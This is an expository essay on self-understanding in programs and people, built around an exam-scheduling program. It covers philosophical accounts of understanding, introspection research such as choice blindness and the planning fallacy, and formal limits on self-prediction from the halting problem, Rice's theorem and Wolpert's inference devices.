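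McCarthy also sketched such a monitor, a reasoning program that runs a theorem prover written by someone else. The reasoning program's own programmer knows little about how the prover works. The program checks the prover's intermediate results, and if too many are redundant, it restarts the prover from a different point and forbids sentences of a certain form. This monitor has much less access than the scheduler has to itself, since it needs neither the prover's code nor the contents of its memory. It has a criterion for redundancy and a way to respond. In this sketch the criterion would come from the programmer, which fits Minsky's view that theories come from elsewhere. The sketch also suggests that machines could have an advantage over brains, because a machine's designers can supply the theory along with the access.

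### What philosophers require

A programmer could store the sentence about the dead end in the scheduler's memory and have the program print it whenever someone asked why it was slow. The program would then hold a true explanation of its own behaviour but still run as slowly as before. Several philosophers have tried to say what is missing in cases like this.

James Woodward argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that a good explanation lets people answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. A *counterfactual prediction* is an answer about what a system would do if its input or some inner part were different. For example, if the university renamed Calculus "Mathematics", the change would matter because the scheduler works in alphabetical order. Chemistry would now come before Mathematics and go into slot 1, Mathematics would later go into slot 2, and Zoology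 would fit into slot 3 at once. The scheduler would never get stuck. The stored sentence does not help anyone work this out, and the log covers only the run that took place.

Stephen Grimm argues in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* (2014) that a person can know from an expert that one thing causes another and still not understand why the effect happens. She also has to grasp how the effect depends on the cause, and this shows in her ability to anticipate what a change in the cause would do to the effect.

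The microprocessor example suggests that a simple version of this requirement is too weak. Jonas and Kording could answer any what-if question about a transistor by changing it and running the simulation. They did this for every transistor and every game, and were hardly closer to understanding the chip. Each answer covered one transistor in one game, and an answer for Donkey Kong was unlikely to hold for another game, whereas an answer about adders would hold for any program that adds.

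Henk de Regt's criterion, developed with Dennis Dieks, handles this better. Under it, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculation. Someone who understands the scheduler's difficulty can see immediately that one more language exam will triple the number of failures, while someone with only a simulation would have to run both lists through it and compare the results.

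In *Understanding as Representation Manipulability* (2013), Daniel Wilkenfeld argued that to understand something is to have a representation of it that one can alter to draw correct inferences. For example, with a sketch of the exams and a line between each clashing pair, a person can erase the line between Art and Zoology and see that Zoology now fits into slot 1. His account is close to Minsky's definition of a model.

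Others think understanding is just well-organised knowledge. In *Understanding Phenomena* (2015), Christoph Kelp proposed that a person would understand something fully if her knowledge of it were complete and as well connected as possible, and that people understand more the closer they come to this. His account explains why understanding comes in degrees and why the log falls short, since it records millions of events but hardly any connections between them. On this view, someone who cannot say what renaming Calculus would do lacks some knowledge, and there is no need for a separate ability called grasping.

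An obvious objection is that what-if questions are endless, so nobody can know all the answers in advance and people must work them out as they arise. A defender of Kelp can reply that people do this by ordinary reasoning from general facts they already know. This reply is reasonable for people, who can usually reason from the facts they know. But a program may store every relevant fact about itself and have no procedure that applies them, and assuming otherwise is the fallacy Turing described about facts and their consequences. It is debatable whether such a program understands itself in Kelp's sense, but it lacks self-understanding as defined here because nothing in it uses the facts to guide a change in its behaviour.

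### Four tests

These requirements suggest four ways to test whether a system understands itself: by how well it predicts its own behavior, explains it, repairs its own faults and foresees its own failures. A system can pass one test and fail another, and it can pass any one of them with little understanding.

A test of prediction should use exam lists the scheduler has never seen, so that it can't rely on stored results. The scheduler must predict how long each list will take before it finishes the run, since afterwards it would only be reporting what happened. However, as the walking fly suggests, a system may predict its normal behaviour well from a wrong model of its workings, so some questions should be about changes to its parts or rules.

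An explanation of behaviour is a claim about what the behaviour depends on, and one can test it by intervening. Testing matters because people often name the wrong causes for their own behaviour. If the scheduler reports that Calculus caused the delay and Danish was irrelevant, a tester can fix Calculus in slot 2 and see the delay disappear, then put Calculus back, fix Danish in slot 3 and see Zoology fail as before. The test needs more than one case, because a misleading explanation can pass a single one. For example, disabling a certain transistor stops Donkey Kong and leaves the other two games running, but this doesn't show that the transistor is for Donkey Kong.

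The biologist Yuri Lazebnik used repair as the standard for understanding in his 2002 essay on whether a biologist could fix a radio, which inspired Jonas and Kording's study. The scheduler would meet this standard if it changed its own backtracking rule and then ran faster on new lists. But so would a program that tried thousands of random changes and kept the best, and so might a patient with a biofeedback device who has no idea how her leg works. The number of attempts therefore matters, because a system that understands the fault should need only a few. It should also be able to predict which lists the change will speed up.

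The last test is whether a system can predict its own failures, like McCarthy's machine with the broken battery sensor. The scheduler could do this with little computation. Before it starts, it counts for each exam how many clashing exams come earlier in the alphabet. If no count exceeds two, the program cannot get stuck, because two exams can block at most two of the three slots. Zoology has three, so the scheduler would correctly warn of a delay. If Calculus were called Mathematics, it would give the same warning, but the warning would be wrong. To avoid this false alarm, the scheduler would have to work out which slots Art, Botany and Chemistry will occupy, and the obvious way is to run part of its own procedure in advance.

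## What introspection gives people, and how well they predict themselves

People cannot inspect their own neural circuitry, but they can usually say at once whether they are in pain or want a cup of tea. According to the strong doctrine of introspective transparency, people cannot be mistaken about their mental states (infallibility) or unaware of them (self-intimation).

Infallibility, the claim that people cannot be wrong about their own mental states, is hard to defend if people learn about those states by detecting them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), a stroke or a neurosurgeon could then break the link between a state and the belief about it. Self-intimation, the claim that people in a mental state know or can know that they are in it, seems easier to defend, at least for simple sensations. Someone may distrust her mother without noticing,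 but it is hard to see how a person who is paying attention could feel cold and be unable to know it.

### Slowly ceasing to feel cold

The philosopher Timothy Williamson (1996) argued that this can happen. In his example, a woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold, so she knows it whenever she is in a position to know it. Her feelings change too gradually for her to notice any difference from one millisecond to the next. If dawn is at six o'clock, the morning lasts 21.6 million milliseconds. Four claims about it cannot all be true:

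1. At dawn she feels cold.
2. At noon she does not feel cold.
3. Whenever she feels cold, she knows that she does.
4. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later.

Claims 1 and 3 imply that she knows at dawn that she feels cold. Claim 4 then implies that she still feels cold a millisecond later, and claim 3 implies that she knows it then too. Repeating this reasoning 21.6 million times leads to the conclusion that she feels cold at noon, which contradicts claim 2. Claims 1 and 2 are true by the description of the morning, so either claim 3, which is the doctrine, or claim 4 must be false.

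Claim 4 rests on the idea that knowledge needs a margin for error. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, gives the example of someone who looks out of a window and correctly believes that it is raining, but is actually seeing a film of rain on a screen. They do not know that it is raining, because they would have believed the same if the rain had just stopped. Similarly, if the woman could easily have gone on believing that she felt cold a millisecond after the feeling ended, her belief in the last cold millisecond would be true partly by luck, and so would not be knowledge.

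The main reply is that she could not easily have gone on believing that she felt cold after the feeling stopped. Berker (2008), in *Luminosity Regained*, argued that Williamson's reasoning works only if feelings and beliefs about them can differ radically even under ideal reflection. No serious defender of the doctrine would grant this. If feeling cold while attending to the feeling partly consists in believing that one feels cold, the belief ends exactly when the feeling does, and there is no similar case in which she believes it mistakenly.

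Srinivasan answers by appealing to degrees of confidence. The woman's confidence that she feels cold falls gradually as she warms up. Even if her outright belief stopped at the right millisecond, she would be almost as confident just afterwards, when she no longer felt cold, as she had been just before. Her earlier confidence is so close to being misplaced that it is too unreliable for knowledge. This version of the argument relies on an assumption about how human confidence behaves, so the doctrine becomes partly an empirical question about people. De Rizzo (2025), in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, argues that the argument may still not apply to beliefs, because believing something plausibly consists in having a certain degree of confidence in it. A gradual loss of confidence is then a change in the belief itself, and what people think about their own beliefs may change along with it.

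A different reply concedes the case of feeling cold. In *What It's Like To Have a Cognitive Home*, Duncan points out that the woman can attend to her sensation and think "I feel *thus*", where "thus" picks out that exact sensation. She cannot have this thought without having the sensation, so she cannot be wrong. But the thought lasts only as long as the sensation, so she cannot still have it in the afternoon, let alone use it to predict how she will feel tomorrow.

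Minsky had a more mechanical reason for doubting that people know their present state. In *Self-Examination*, another section of *The Society of Mind*, he wrote that the idea of a mind's "present state" makes little psychological sense because signals take time to pass between its parts. Each attempt to reflect on the state also changes it, so the result is like a photograph of something moving too fast.

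Even if Williamson's argument is right, it makes little practical difference. The woman still knows at dawn that she is cold, and her knowledge fails only near the boundary. It would also make little difference if the argument were wrong and the doctrine true, because knowing for certain that she feels cold does not tell her whether she will get up and fetch a coat. Philosophers generally limit introspection by definition to a person's current or very recent mental life. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a voter may know by introspection how she now feels about the candidates in an election, but not that she will be depressed if hers loses.

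### Two other meanings of transparency

Gareth Evans described the transparency method in 1982 with an example. Someone asked "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?" considers armies and alliances, just as she would if asked whether there will be one. The philosopher Alex Byrne states the method as a rule: if *p*, believe that you believe that *p*. The rule works even for people who are wrong about *p*. Someone who misjudges the alliances and concludes that war is coming will still correctly report that she believes it.

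Richard Moran extends the idea to intentions. When someone asks a man whether he intends to give to a charity, he considers whether the charity deserves the money and makes up his mind. He then knows what he intends, but to predict what he will do, he also needs the premise that he generally carries out such intentions. Thinking about the charity's merits gives him no evidence for that.

Thomas Metzinger uses "transparent" in yet another sense. In *Being No One* (2003), he calls a representation transparent if the person who has it cannot recognise it as a representation, because her attention does not reach the processing that produced it. Someone looking through a clean window sees the bird outside but overlooks the glass. Metzinger holds that the brain's model of the whole person is transparent in this way, so people do not experience it as a model and take themselves to be in direct contact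 with a self. An amputee with a phantom arm feels an arm that is not there, and knowing about the amputation does not make it feel like a model.

On Metzinger's account, a self-model is transparent when its owner does not recognise it as a model. This implies nothing about how well the model predicts. A model of one's arm may predict the arm's next movement very well, but it would do so equally well if its owner recognised it as a model. Transparency may even do harm, since people seldom check what they do not recognise as a guess.

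### Explaining what one has just done

Psychologists have mostly tested whether people know the causes of their behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes that lead from a stimulus to a response. In their best-known study, shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when the experimenters suggested it.

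In another study, by Nisbett and Bellows, participants judged a job applicant from a description. Some expected to meet her, which strongly affected how flexible they thought she was, though they denied it. Participants who heard that she had knocked over a cup of coffee said this changed how sympathetic she seemed, but it had made no difference. Outsiders who guessed what would influence such judgements gave much the same answers as the participants. Nisbett concluded that both groups relied on shared theories about what influences judgements.

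Critics soon objected that some of these studies used unsuitable statistics, and that a reanalysis of the applicant study showed that participants did have some access to their reasons. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to reveal. This seems right. A shopper who says she chose the last pair because it felt softer may be correctly reporting what she thought as she handled it. The claim that its position made it feel softer is about what she would have thought if the pairs had been in a different order. The experimenters discovered this effect by comparing the choices of many shoppers, a comparison no single shopper could make. Nisbett and Wilson themselves held that people can know their attitudes and current sensations with "near certainty".

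Reports are also more trustworthy under some conditions than others. *Introspection, psychology of* (Von Eckhardt, 2017) discusses Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion alongside the work of Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who modelled how people produce such reports to work out when to trust them. Ericsson and Simon favoured asking people to think aloud while solving a problem, or to report immediately afterwards, over asking them to explain themselves later.

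In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested how people explain their choices without having to compare groups. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and sometimes asked for the reasons. On three of the fifteen trials, he used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected photograph instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that participants noticed only 28% of the switches in this line of experiments. When they missed one, 13% of the time they cited a feature that the face they had chosen did not have. One participant, who had picked a dark-haired woman, said he had chosen the woman in front of him because he loved blondes.

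Johansson and colleagues also compared these explanations with the ones people gave for their real choices and found no systematic difference in confidence, emotion, detail or length. This suggests that people may also make up many of their ordinary explanations on the spot, but does not prove it, because a sincere report and an invention can sound alike.

The effect, called choice blindness, also occurs outside the laboratory. Hall and colleagues (2010) let supermarket customers taste two jams or smell two teas, then secretly swapped them before the customers tried their favourite again. Customers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg reversed two of the answers people had just given in a survey of moral opinions. Sixty-nine percent of the participants missed at least one reversal, and many then argued for the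 opposite of what they had written.

### Predicting gifts, deadlines and anxiety

People who explain their behavior badly might still predict it well. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning tested how well people predict themselves in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000). About five weeks before a charity sold daffodils at Cornell University, they asked students whether they would buy any. 83% said they would, and on average they expected 56% of their fellow students to do so. Only 43% bought one, so the students overestimated themselves by 40 percentage points and others by 13. In another experiment, people predicted that they would give away $2.44 of a $5 payment and that others would give $1.83. The actual average was $1.53.

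Epley and Dunning's explanation is that people forecast others from how people usually behave, and themselves from their own good character. In a 2006 follow-up, *The Mixed Blessings of Self-Knowledge in Behavioral Prediction*, they separated two kinds of accuracy. People's forecasts of their own behaviour were more biased than their forecasts of other people's, because they expected themselves to behave better than they did. But their forecasts of their own behaviour better distinguished those who would do a thing from those who would not. A student who says she will buy a daffodil is more likely to buy one than a student who says she will not, even though more students say they will buy one than do. This fits *privileged access*, which a system has if it can use information about itself that an outsider with the same behavioural evidence cannot. The best forecaster would combine the student's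 own answer with the usual rate of buying.

Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross found a similar bias in predictions about time, known as the planning fallacy. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), they asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their honours theses. The average forecast was 34 days, or 49 days if everything went as badly as it possibly could. The students took 55 days on average. Only about 30% finished by their forecast date, and fewer than half by their worst-case date. When other students thought aloud while forecasting, they talked mainly about their plans and hardly ever about how long such work had taken them before. Observers who forecast someone else's finishing time made the opposite mistake and overestimated it.

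The bias does not affect every task. In a review of research on such forecasts, Torleif Halkjelsvik and Magne Jørgensen (2012) found that people tend to underestimate how long large tasks will take but often overestimate small ones. So a person cannot correct all her forecasts by adding a fixed percentage.

In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), Simine Vazire tested whether people judge their own traits better than their friends do. She had 165 students rated by themselves, four friends and up to four strangers, then compared the ratings with the students' behaviour in tests that included a stressful situation, a group discussion and an intelligence test. The students were the best judges of traits such as anxiety, which others cannot easily see. Their friends were the best judges of intelligence and creativity, where people have a motive to flatter themselves. For talkativeness and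 similar traits, all three groups did about equally well. Forecasts made from self-knowledge can therefore be better or worse than an outsider's, depending on the trait.

### Interpretation or inner access

Peter Carruthers thinks people know their own thoughts the same way they know other people's. *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (Carruthers, 2011) argues that people have a single "mindreading" faculty for working out what anyone thinks, and that it can use only sensory information. A person has more of this information about herself, because nobody else can hear her inner speech or see her mental images. But when she silently says "fees should stay low", she has to interpret the sentence much as she would if a friend had said it.

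Carruthers also suggests why self-knowledge feels direct. In his account, the mindreading faculty assumes that anyone who thinks she is in a mental state is in it. This shortcut saves effort in interpreting other people. When people apply it to themselves, it keeps them from considering that they might be mistaken, so the strong doctrine would seem obvious even if it were false.

Some philosophers, including Alvin Goldman, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, hold that people can also detect some of their own states by a process they cannot apply to anyone else. In *What forms could introspective systems take?*, Kammerer and Frankish (2023) describe a scale on which the two views can be placed. At one end, a system's states directly cause its representations of them, as warmth raises the mercury in a thermometer. At the other, many steps lie between the states and the representations, as with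 the temperature shown by a weather app. They count both as introspection if the system can use the result to control its current behaviour.

A philosopher replying to Carruthers's essay objects that interpretation presupposes direct access. On this view, to learn from her inner speech that she opposes higher fees, a person would need grounds for thinking that she usually believes what she silently says, and she could get them only by checking her beliefs in some other way. The objection holds only if an interpreter must be able to justify her method. People understand a friend's tone of voice without being able to justify how they do it, and a mechanism that interprets inner speech could be just as reliable without its owner knowing why.

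Carruthers's main evidence comes from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having acted against one's own standards. In a typical experiment, students who oppose higher tuition fees write an essay in favour of them. Some believe they chose freely, and others believe they had little choice. Only the students who felt free report weaker opposition afterwards, although their arguments are no better. Carruthers reasons that they feel bad about having argued for something harmful, and feel better once they say they do not much mind higher fees. If they had direct access to their real opinion, they would notice that they were lying and feel worse.

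This finding is now in doubt. David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories and found no significant difference in attitude between those who felt free and those who did not. Writing against one's own view did have some effect on attitudes, compared with writing about something neutral.

Even the original finding has another explanation. When asked, a student may think about fees afresh, as Evans and Moran describe, with her own arguments in mind and a motive to find them convincing. She may then form a new opinion and report it correctly. People often make up their minds when asked, which counts against Carruthers's claim that no plausible mechanism would produce a new belief at that moment.

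He has better support from patients whose surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere, which controls speech, and a snow scene to the right. The patient's left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, pointed to a picture of a shovel. When asked why, the patient said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The patient seems to have interpreted his own action as an observer would, without noticing that he was doing so.

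Believers in inner access accept that people sometimes interpret themselves like this. Carruthers replies that they must explain when people do so and when they do not. A natural proposal is that people detect their present thoughts and feelings but infer the causes of what they do. This explains the cases of the stockings, the job applicant and the shovel. It explains choice blindness less well, because a preference is an attitude and not a cause. One could argue that a preference between two strangers' faces is too slight to leave much to detect, but this is less convincing for the moral survey.

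Nick Chater takes a more radical view in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018) than Carruthers, who thinks that people have beliefs and preferences but can be wrong about them. Chater argues that there are mostly none to discover, because people improvise their opinions and motives as they need them and try to stay consistent with what they have said and done before. If so, an invented reason should influence later choices. Johansson, Chater and colleagues (2014) found that when participants chose between the same faces again, those who had received the wrong photograph became more likely to pick the face they had first rejected. But Vazire's students differed from one another in lasting ways that their friends could recognise. Chater can attribute these differences to habit and memory, though even these would give a self-model something stable to describe.

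The best evidence for inner access comes from thoughts that seem to involve no words or images. Russell Hurlburt gives people beepers that go off at unpredictable times and asks what was in their minds just before the beep. In a 2008 study by Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt, participants described a thought without words, images or other symbols in about a fifth of the samples. On Carruthers's theory, these participants seem to have had nothing to interpret. He can reply that they unknowingly inferred the thought from their situation, and there is no independent record of the thought to settle the matter.

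The forecasting errors do not decide between the two views. If students had used the same method and the same kind of evidence to forecast themselves and others, they should not have been so much more optimistic about their own daffodil purchases. They must have considered something else, probably their intentions, but they could have learned of these either by detecting them or by interpreting their inner speech. Anxiety does not decide between the views either, since Carruthers accepts that people can feel their own nerves.

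Limited introspective access is an even weaker explanation for why students finish theses later than they predict, because the students could remember how long earlier work had taken. Buehler and colleagues asked some students to recall this before forecasting, and it did not make them less optimistic. The bias disappeared only when students also had to describe how their past experience applied to the current task.

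## Predicting oneself by running oneself forward

A program can predict what it will do on an input by running a copy of itself on that input and watching what the copy does. A student who wants to know how long her thesis will take has no such option, because she cannot write it once as a trial. If the program is deterministic, the copy does exactly what the program itself would have done.

### What a simulation costs

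In the fifteen-exam example, the scheduler tries an exam in a slot 265,741 times before it finishes the timetable. If each attempt takes 100 machine steps and the machine performs a million steps per second, the run lasts about 27 seconds. To find this out in advance, the scheduler could run its own code through an interpreter, which needs several steps of its own for each step it carries out. If it needs ten, the simulation takes 4 minutes and 26 seconds, almost four minutes longer than producing the timetable directly.

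Running the copy directly, without an interpreter, reduces the work to one step per simulated step. The copy still finishes no sooner than the original would have, and by then it has already produced the timetable, leaving nothing to forecast.

The scheduler could finish the simulation before starting its real run, and correctly announce that the run will take 27 seconds. But someone waiting for the timetable wants to know how long the whole program will take, including the simulation. To predict that, the scheduler has to simulate a copy of the whole program, which has to simulate another copy, and so on without end. If each level slows things down tenfold, a single step of the seventh copy takes ten seconds.

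This plan fails however cleverly the program is written, because a program that simulates its entire run step by step and also does other work can never finish. Suppose the whole program took *T* steps. The simulation would take at least *T* steps, and the ordinary work of timetabling would take another *R*. So *T* would have to be at least *T* + *R*, which is impossible for any finite *T*.

The scheduler can avoid the regress by calculating how long its simulation takes instead of simulating the simulation. After 266 seconds of simulating only the timetabling, it can divide that time by ten, add the result to the 266 seconds, and report that the timetable will be ready at 292 seconds. This forecast is correct for the whole program, but it arrives after ten-elevenths of the running time has passed.

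A second machine that is a thousand times faster could simulate the scheduler, including its interpreter, in about a quarter of a second, but this is ordinary prediction from outside. If the two machines count as one system, the system can predict its slow part, but the fast part has the same problem predicting itself that the scheduler had.

### Popper's argument

In a 1950 article, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a calculating machine could not predict all its own future results, even in a world that obeys Newton's laws. He used this limit against Pierre-Simon Laplace's idea of an intellect that could calculate the entire future from the laws of physics and the present position and velocity of every particle. The article expanded a talk Popper had given in November 1948, according to the catalogue of his papers in the Online Archive of California.

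Popper's argument was directed at an *embedded predictor*, one that is part of the world or system whose behaviour it predicts. The philosophers Rummens and Cuypers say that a universe has embedded predictability if some subsystem, such as a very powerful computer, can predict all the universe's future events. A predictor outside the universe would not have to predict itself.

Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* identifies a physical strand and a logical strand in Popper's case. In the physical strand, once the predicted system acquires information about the predictor, its future behaviour depends on the predictor's. The two then form a single system, so the predictor has to predict itself. In the logical strand, Popper argued that it cannot do so, relying on Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent set of rules for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. Takács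 points out that the argument therefore depends on whether Gödel's theorem applies to physical predictors. The physical strand alone shows that predicting others can turn into predicting oneself, but not that predicting oneself must fail.

Popper gave a further reason in *The Open Universe*, largely written by 1962 and published in 1982. As the biologist John Maynard Smith summarised it in the London Review of Books, tiny differences in starting conditions can lead to very large differences later, so nobody can say in general how accurately one must know the present to predict the future with a given accuracy. This is a serious problem for weather forecasters, but not for the scheduler, which can read its digital state exactly. Maynard Smith called the argument about self-prediction "reasonable". He had himself rejected Laplace's idea because no calculator smaller than the universe could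 hold the necessary information.

The sources disagree about how much Popper thought he had proved. Takács reads him as taking the impossibility of self-prediction to suggest that the universe as a whole is indeterministic. Maynard Smith reports that Popper did not think anyone could refute the philosophical claim that the future is fixed, and wanted only to show that science does not imply it. The more modest conclusion is better, because each step of the scheduler fixes the next whether or not the scheduler can predict where the steps will lead.

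### The halting problem

A proof that goes back to Turing's work in 1936 establishes, without relying on physics, a limit on predicting whether a program will ever stop. Simulating a program can confirm that it stops, but not, in general, that it never will, because a program that has run for a year may stop tomorrow. A perfect halting predictor would take any program's text and any input and, after a finite time, correctly answer "stops" or "runs on".

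As in Kleene's proof, a program can receive any program's text as its input, including its own. One can imagine a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text. Its top corner might look like this:

| Program | Given text of A | Given text of B | Given text of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stops | runs on | stops |
| B | stops | runs on | runs on |
| C | runs on | stops | stops |

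The entries from the top left to the bottom right show what each program does when it receives its own text. A diagonal argument builds a program that does the opposite of each of these entries:

1. Suppose that someone has written a perfect halting predictor.
2. Write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program and asks the predictor whether that program stops when it receives its own text. If the answer is "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs on", Contrary stops.
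3. Give Contrary its own text. If the predictor answers "stops", Contrary runs on. If it answers "runs on", Contrary stops.

The predictor is wrong either way, so no perfect halting predictor can exist. Contrary keeps running when given A's text, stops when given B's, and keeps running when given C's, so it differs from every row of the table in at least one place, even though the table was supposed to include every program.

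Everything in Contrary except the predictor is easy to write. By Kleene's recursion theorem, such a program can obtain its own text without being given it. A program that could perfectly predict whether any program stops could therefore predict whether it will stop itself, and then do the opposite.

The theorem rules out a single method that is right about all programs, but it does not identify a particular program whose outcome is unknowable. For any one program and input, either "stops" or "runs on" is the correct answer, and a program that just prints that answer gets it right.

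### Rice's theorem

A program might analyse its own source code to predict more than whether it will stop. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, describe Rice's theorem as a generalisation of Turing's result to other properties of programs. The theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. No general method can determine from a program's text whether it has such a property.

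Suppose, for example, that a method could always tell whether a program produces a correct timetable for every exam list that allows one. To find out whether a program *p* stops on a given input, one could write a scheduler that first runs *p* on that input, ignores the result, and then makes timetables by a correct procedure. This scheduler works if *p* stops, but never produces a timetable if *p* runs forever. The method would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

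For a system that can rewrite itself, an important question is whether a new version will do the same as the old one on every input. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for answering it. Questions about a program's text remain easy, such as how many lines it has or whether it contains an instruction to delete files. Questions about what a program does within a fixed number of steps are also easy. For example, one can find out whether it stops within a million steps by running it for that long.

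Brcic and Yampolskiy also propose their own theorem, that no agent can be perfectly self-aware, but they only sketch a proof, so it is much less secure than Rice's theorem.

### Machines with finite memory

The halting theorem assumes that programs can use as much memory as they need. Real machines have a fixed amount, which makes halting decidable in principle. A machine with *n* bits has 2^*n* states. If it receives no new input and returns to an earlier state, it will loop forever. A program that has not stopped after 2^*n* steps must have repeated a state, so it will never stop.

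This test is almost useless, because even a machine with 100 bits has about 10^30 states, and at a billion steps per second the test could take 40 trillion years. For the scheduler's machine, which has 8 million bits, the number of states has over 2.4 million digits. A machine with *n* bits of memory also could not apply the test to itself, because counting to 2^*n* would take all *n* bits.

A less demanding test runs two copies of the program, one at twice the speed of the other. If the fast copy later reaches the same state as the slow one, the program is in a loop. The test needs the memory of two machines and detects short loops quickly, but a program may pass through an enormous number of different states before it repeats one.

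A time-limited version of the diagonal argument applies to finite machines too. For any forecaster that reads a program's text and predicts whether the program will print "yes" or "no", we can write a program that runs the forecaster on the program's own text for up to a billion steps. If the forecaster answers within that limit, the program prints the opposite answer; otherwise it prints "no". Either way the program stops, and the forecaster has failed to give the correct answer within a billion steps.

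If interpreting the forecaster takes ten steps for each of its steps, the program runs for about ten billion steps. The forecaster therefore could not predict the outcome in the first tenth of the run. The same argument works with any number in place of a billion, as long as the machine has room for both programs and a counter, and a counter up to a billion takes only 30 bits. So no forecaster can always give the correct answer much sooner than the program does.

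Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if nobody can find its outcome much faster than by working through its steps. The time-limit argument shows that for every forecaster, there is some program it cannot shortcut. It does not show that any particular program is irreducible, since another forecaster might have the right answer stored. For a program that accepts many inputs, proving irreducibility is usually hard, because it means ruling out every much faster method anyone might find.

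### Wolpert's inference devices

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved a limit that holds for any physical device, including predictors that are not ordinary programs. He starts from the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An *inference device* consists of two functions on this set. The setup function gives the device's configuration in each history, including its program, its data and the question put to it. The conclusion function gives its answer, yes or no, and each answer must occur in at least one history.

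A device infers a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, if for each value the quantity can take, some setup of the device guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does the quantity have this value?" In symbols, a device with setup function *X* and conclusion function *Y* infers a quantity Γ if, for every value *g* that Γ can take, there is a possible setup *x* such that in all histories with *X* = *x*, *Y* is "yes" exactly when Γ = *g*.

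Wolpert proved that for every device there is a yes-or-no quantity it cannot infer. One such quantity, Γ, is the opposite of the device's own conclusion. When someone asks the device whether Γ is "yes", the correct answer is "yes" in exactly the histories where the device concludes "no", so the device is wrong however it is set up. He later called this the first "demon theorem", after Laplace's demon, in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017).

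The question need not mention the device. Suppose the universe is deterministic and the device answers at noon. Consider the set of midnight states that follow from every possible noon state in which the device shows "yes". If we ask the device whether the universe will be in a state outside this set at midnight, the correct answer is still the opposite of what the device says at noon.

The definition does not involve time, so the theorem holds even if the device is infinitely fast or gives its answer after the event. It also holds if the device can solve the halting problem, or if its input includes the correct answer. The same reasoning rules out an infallible general-purpose recorder or measuring instrument. The theorem does not rely on unlimited memory, since it holds even when the universe has only a finite number of possible states.

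Wolpert applied the idea to computers in an earlier pair of papers. In *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part I*, he showed that no computer can be guaranteed to predict every outside system before the event, assuming only that the universe could hold another equally powerful computer. In the sequel, *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part II*, he proved that no physical computer is predictable to itself, because a computer's prediction cannot be its own opposite.

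These theorems rule out less than their generality suggests. A device that has to answer yes or no will always be right about "Will you answer yes?" and always wrong about "Will you answer no?" The impossible task in Wolpert's basic proof is the second question in another form. One such question is enough to refute Laplace's claim, which allowed no exceptions, but few people need it answered.

*New proof reveals fundamental limits of scientific knowledge* (Marshall, 2018) illustrates Wolpert's theorem about pairs of devices with two scientists, Bob and Alice, either of whom can ask any question regardless of what the other asks. Suppose Bob can set himself up so that his answer always matches Alice's, and Alice can set herself up so that hers is always the opposite of Bob's. If they both did this at once, their answers would have to be both the same and opposite, so at least one of them cannot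 do it.

Marshall adds that, in Wolpert's framework, one scientist at two moments counts as two devices. The scientist today and the same scientist tomorrow therefore cannot both be certain of inferring each other's conclusions, as long as today's setup does not restrict tomorrow's. Records can break this condition. If the scheduler starts tomorrow with today's log in its memory, some combinations of setups are impossible, and the theorem does not apply.

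Wolpert also defined a *self-aware device*, whose output includes both its answer and the question it takes itself to be answering. He does not mean that the device is conscious. The device must be able to give either answer to each of its questions. A computer and the scientist who remembers what she asked it together count as one such device.

The extra component limits what the device can ask. If it has ten questions, it has twenty possible outputs, since it can answer "yes" or "no" to each. It would need twenty questions to ask about every output ("Did you consider question 4 and answer yes?"). Adding questions does not help, because each new one adds two outputs. So a self-aware device with a finite number of questions cannot pose every question about its own output, regardless of how accurately it answers. It can still ask about some outputs, and a designer could choose the ones that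 matter.

### What the scheduler can still predict

None of these theorems prevents people from proving things about particular programs. For example, we can prove that the scheduler always halts, because each exam has three slots to try and the program never returns to an arrangement it has abandoned. With fifteen exams, it can make at most 3 + 9 + … + 3^15 = 21,523,359 attempts, which would take about 36 minutes. The scheduler can calculate this limit before it starts. The limit is a poor estimate for a run that takes 27 seconds, but the scheduler is certain not to exceed it.

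Restricting the inputs can give a much better forecast. If no exam on the list clashes with more than two earlier ones, the scheduler cannot get stuck. It then makes at most three attempts per exam, or 45 for fifteen exams, and finishes in less than a hundredth of a second.

Where behaviour is regular, a formula can replace the simulation. Suppose we change only the number of language exams in the fifteen-exam list, from ten to *L*, keeping them all between Chemistry and Zoology in the alphabet and free of clashes. The scheduler then makes (3^(*L*+2) + 2*L* + 21)/2 attempts. With ten language exams, this gives the 265,741 attempts of the original run. With forty, it gives about 5.5 × 10^19, which would take the scheduler some 170 million years. A program with this formula could warn of this immediately, without running a simulation that would take too long to be useful.

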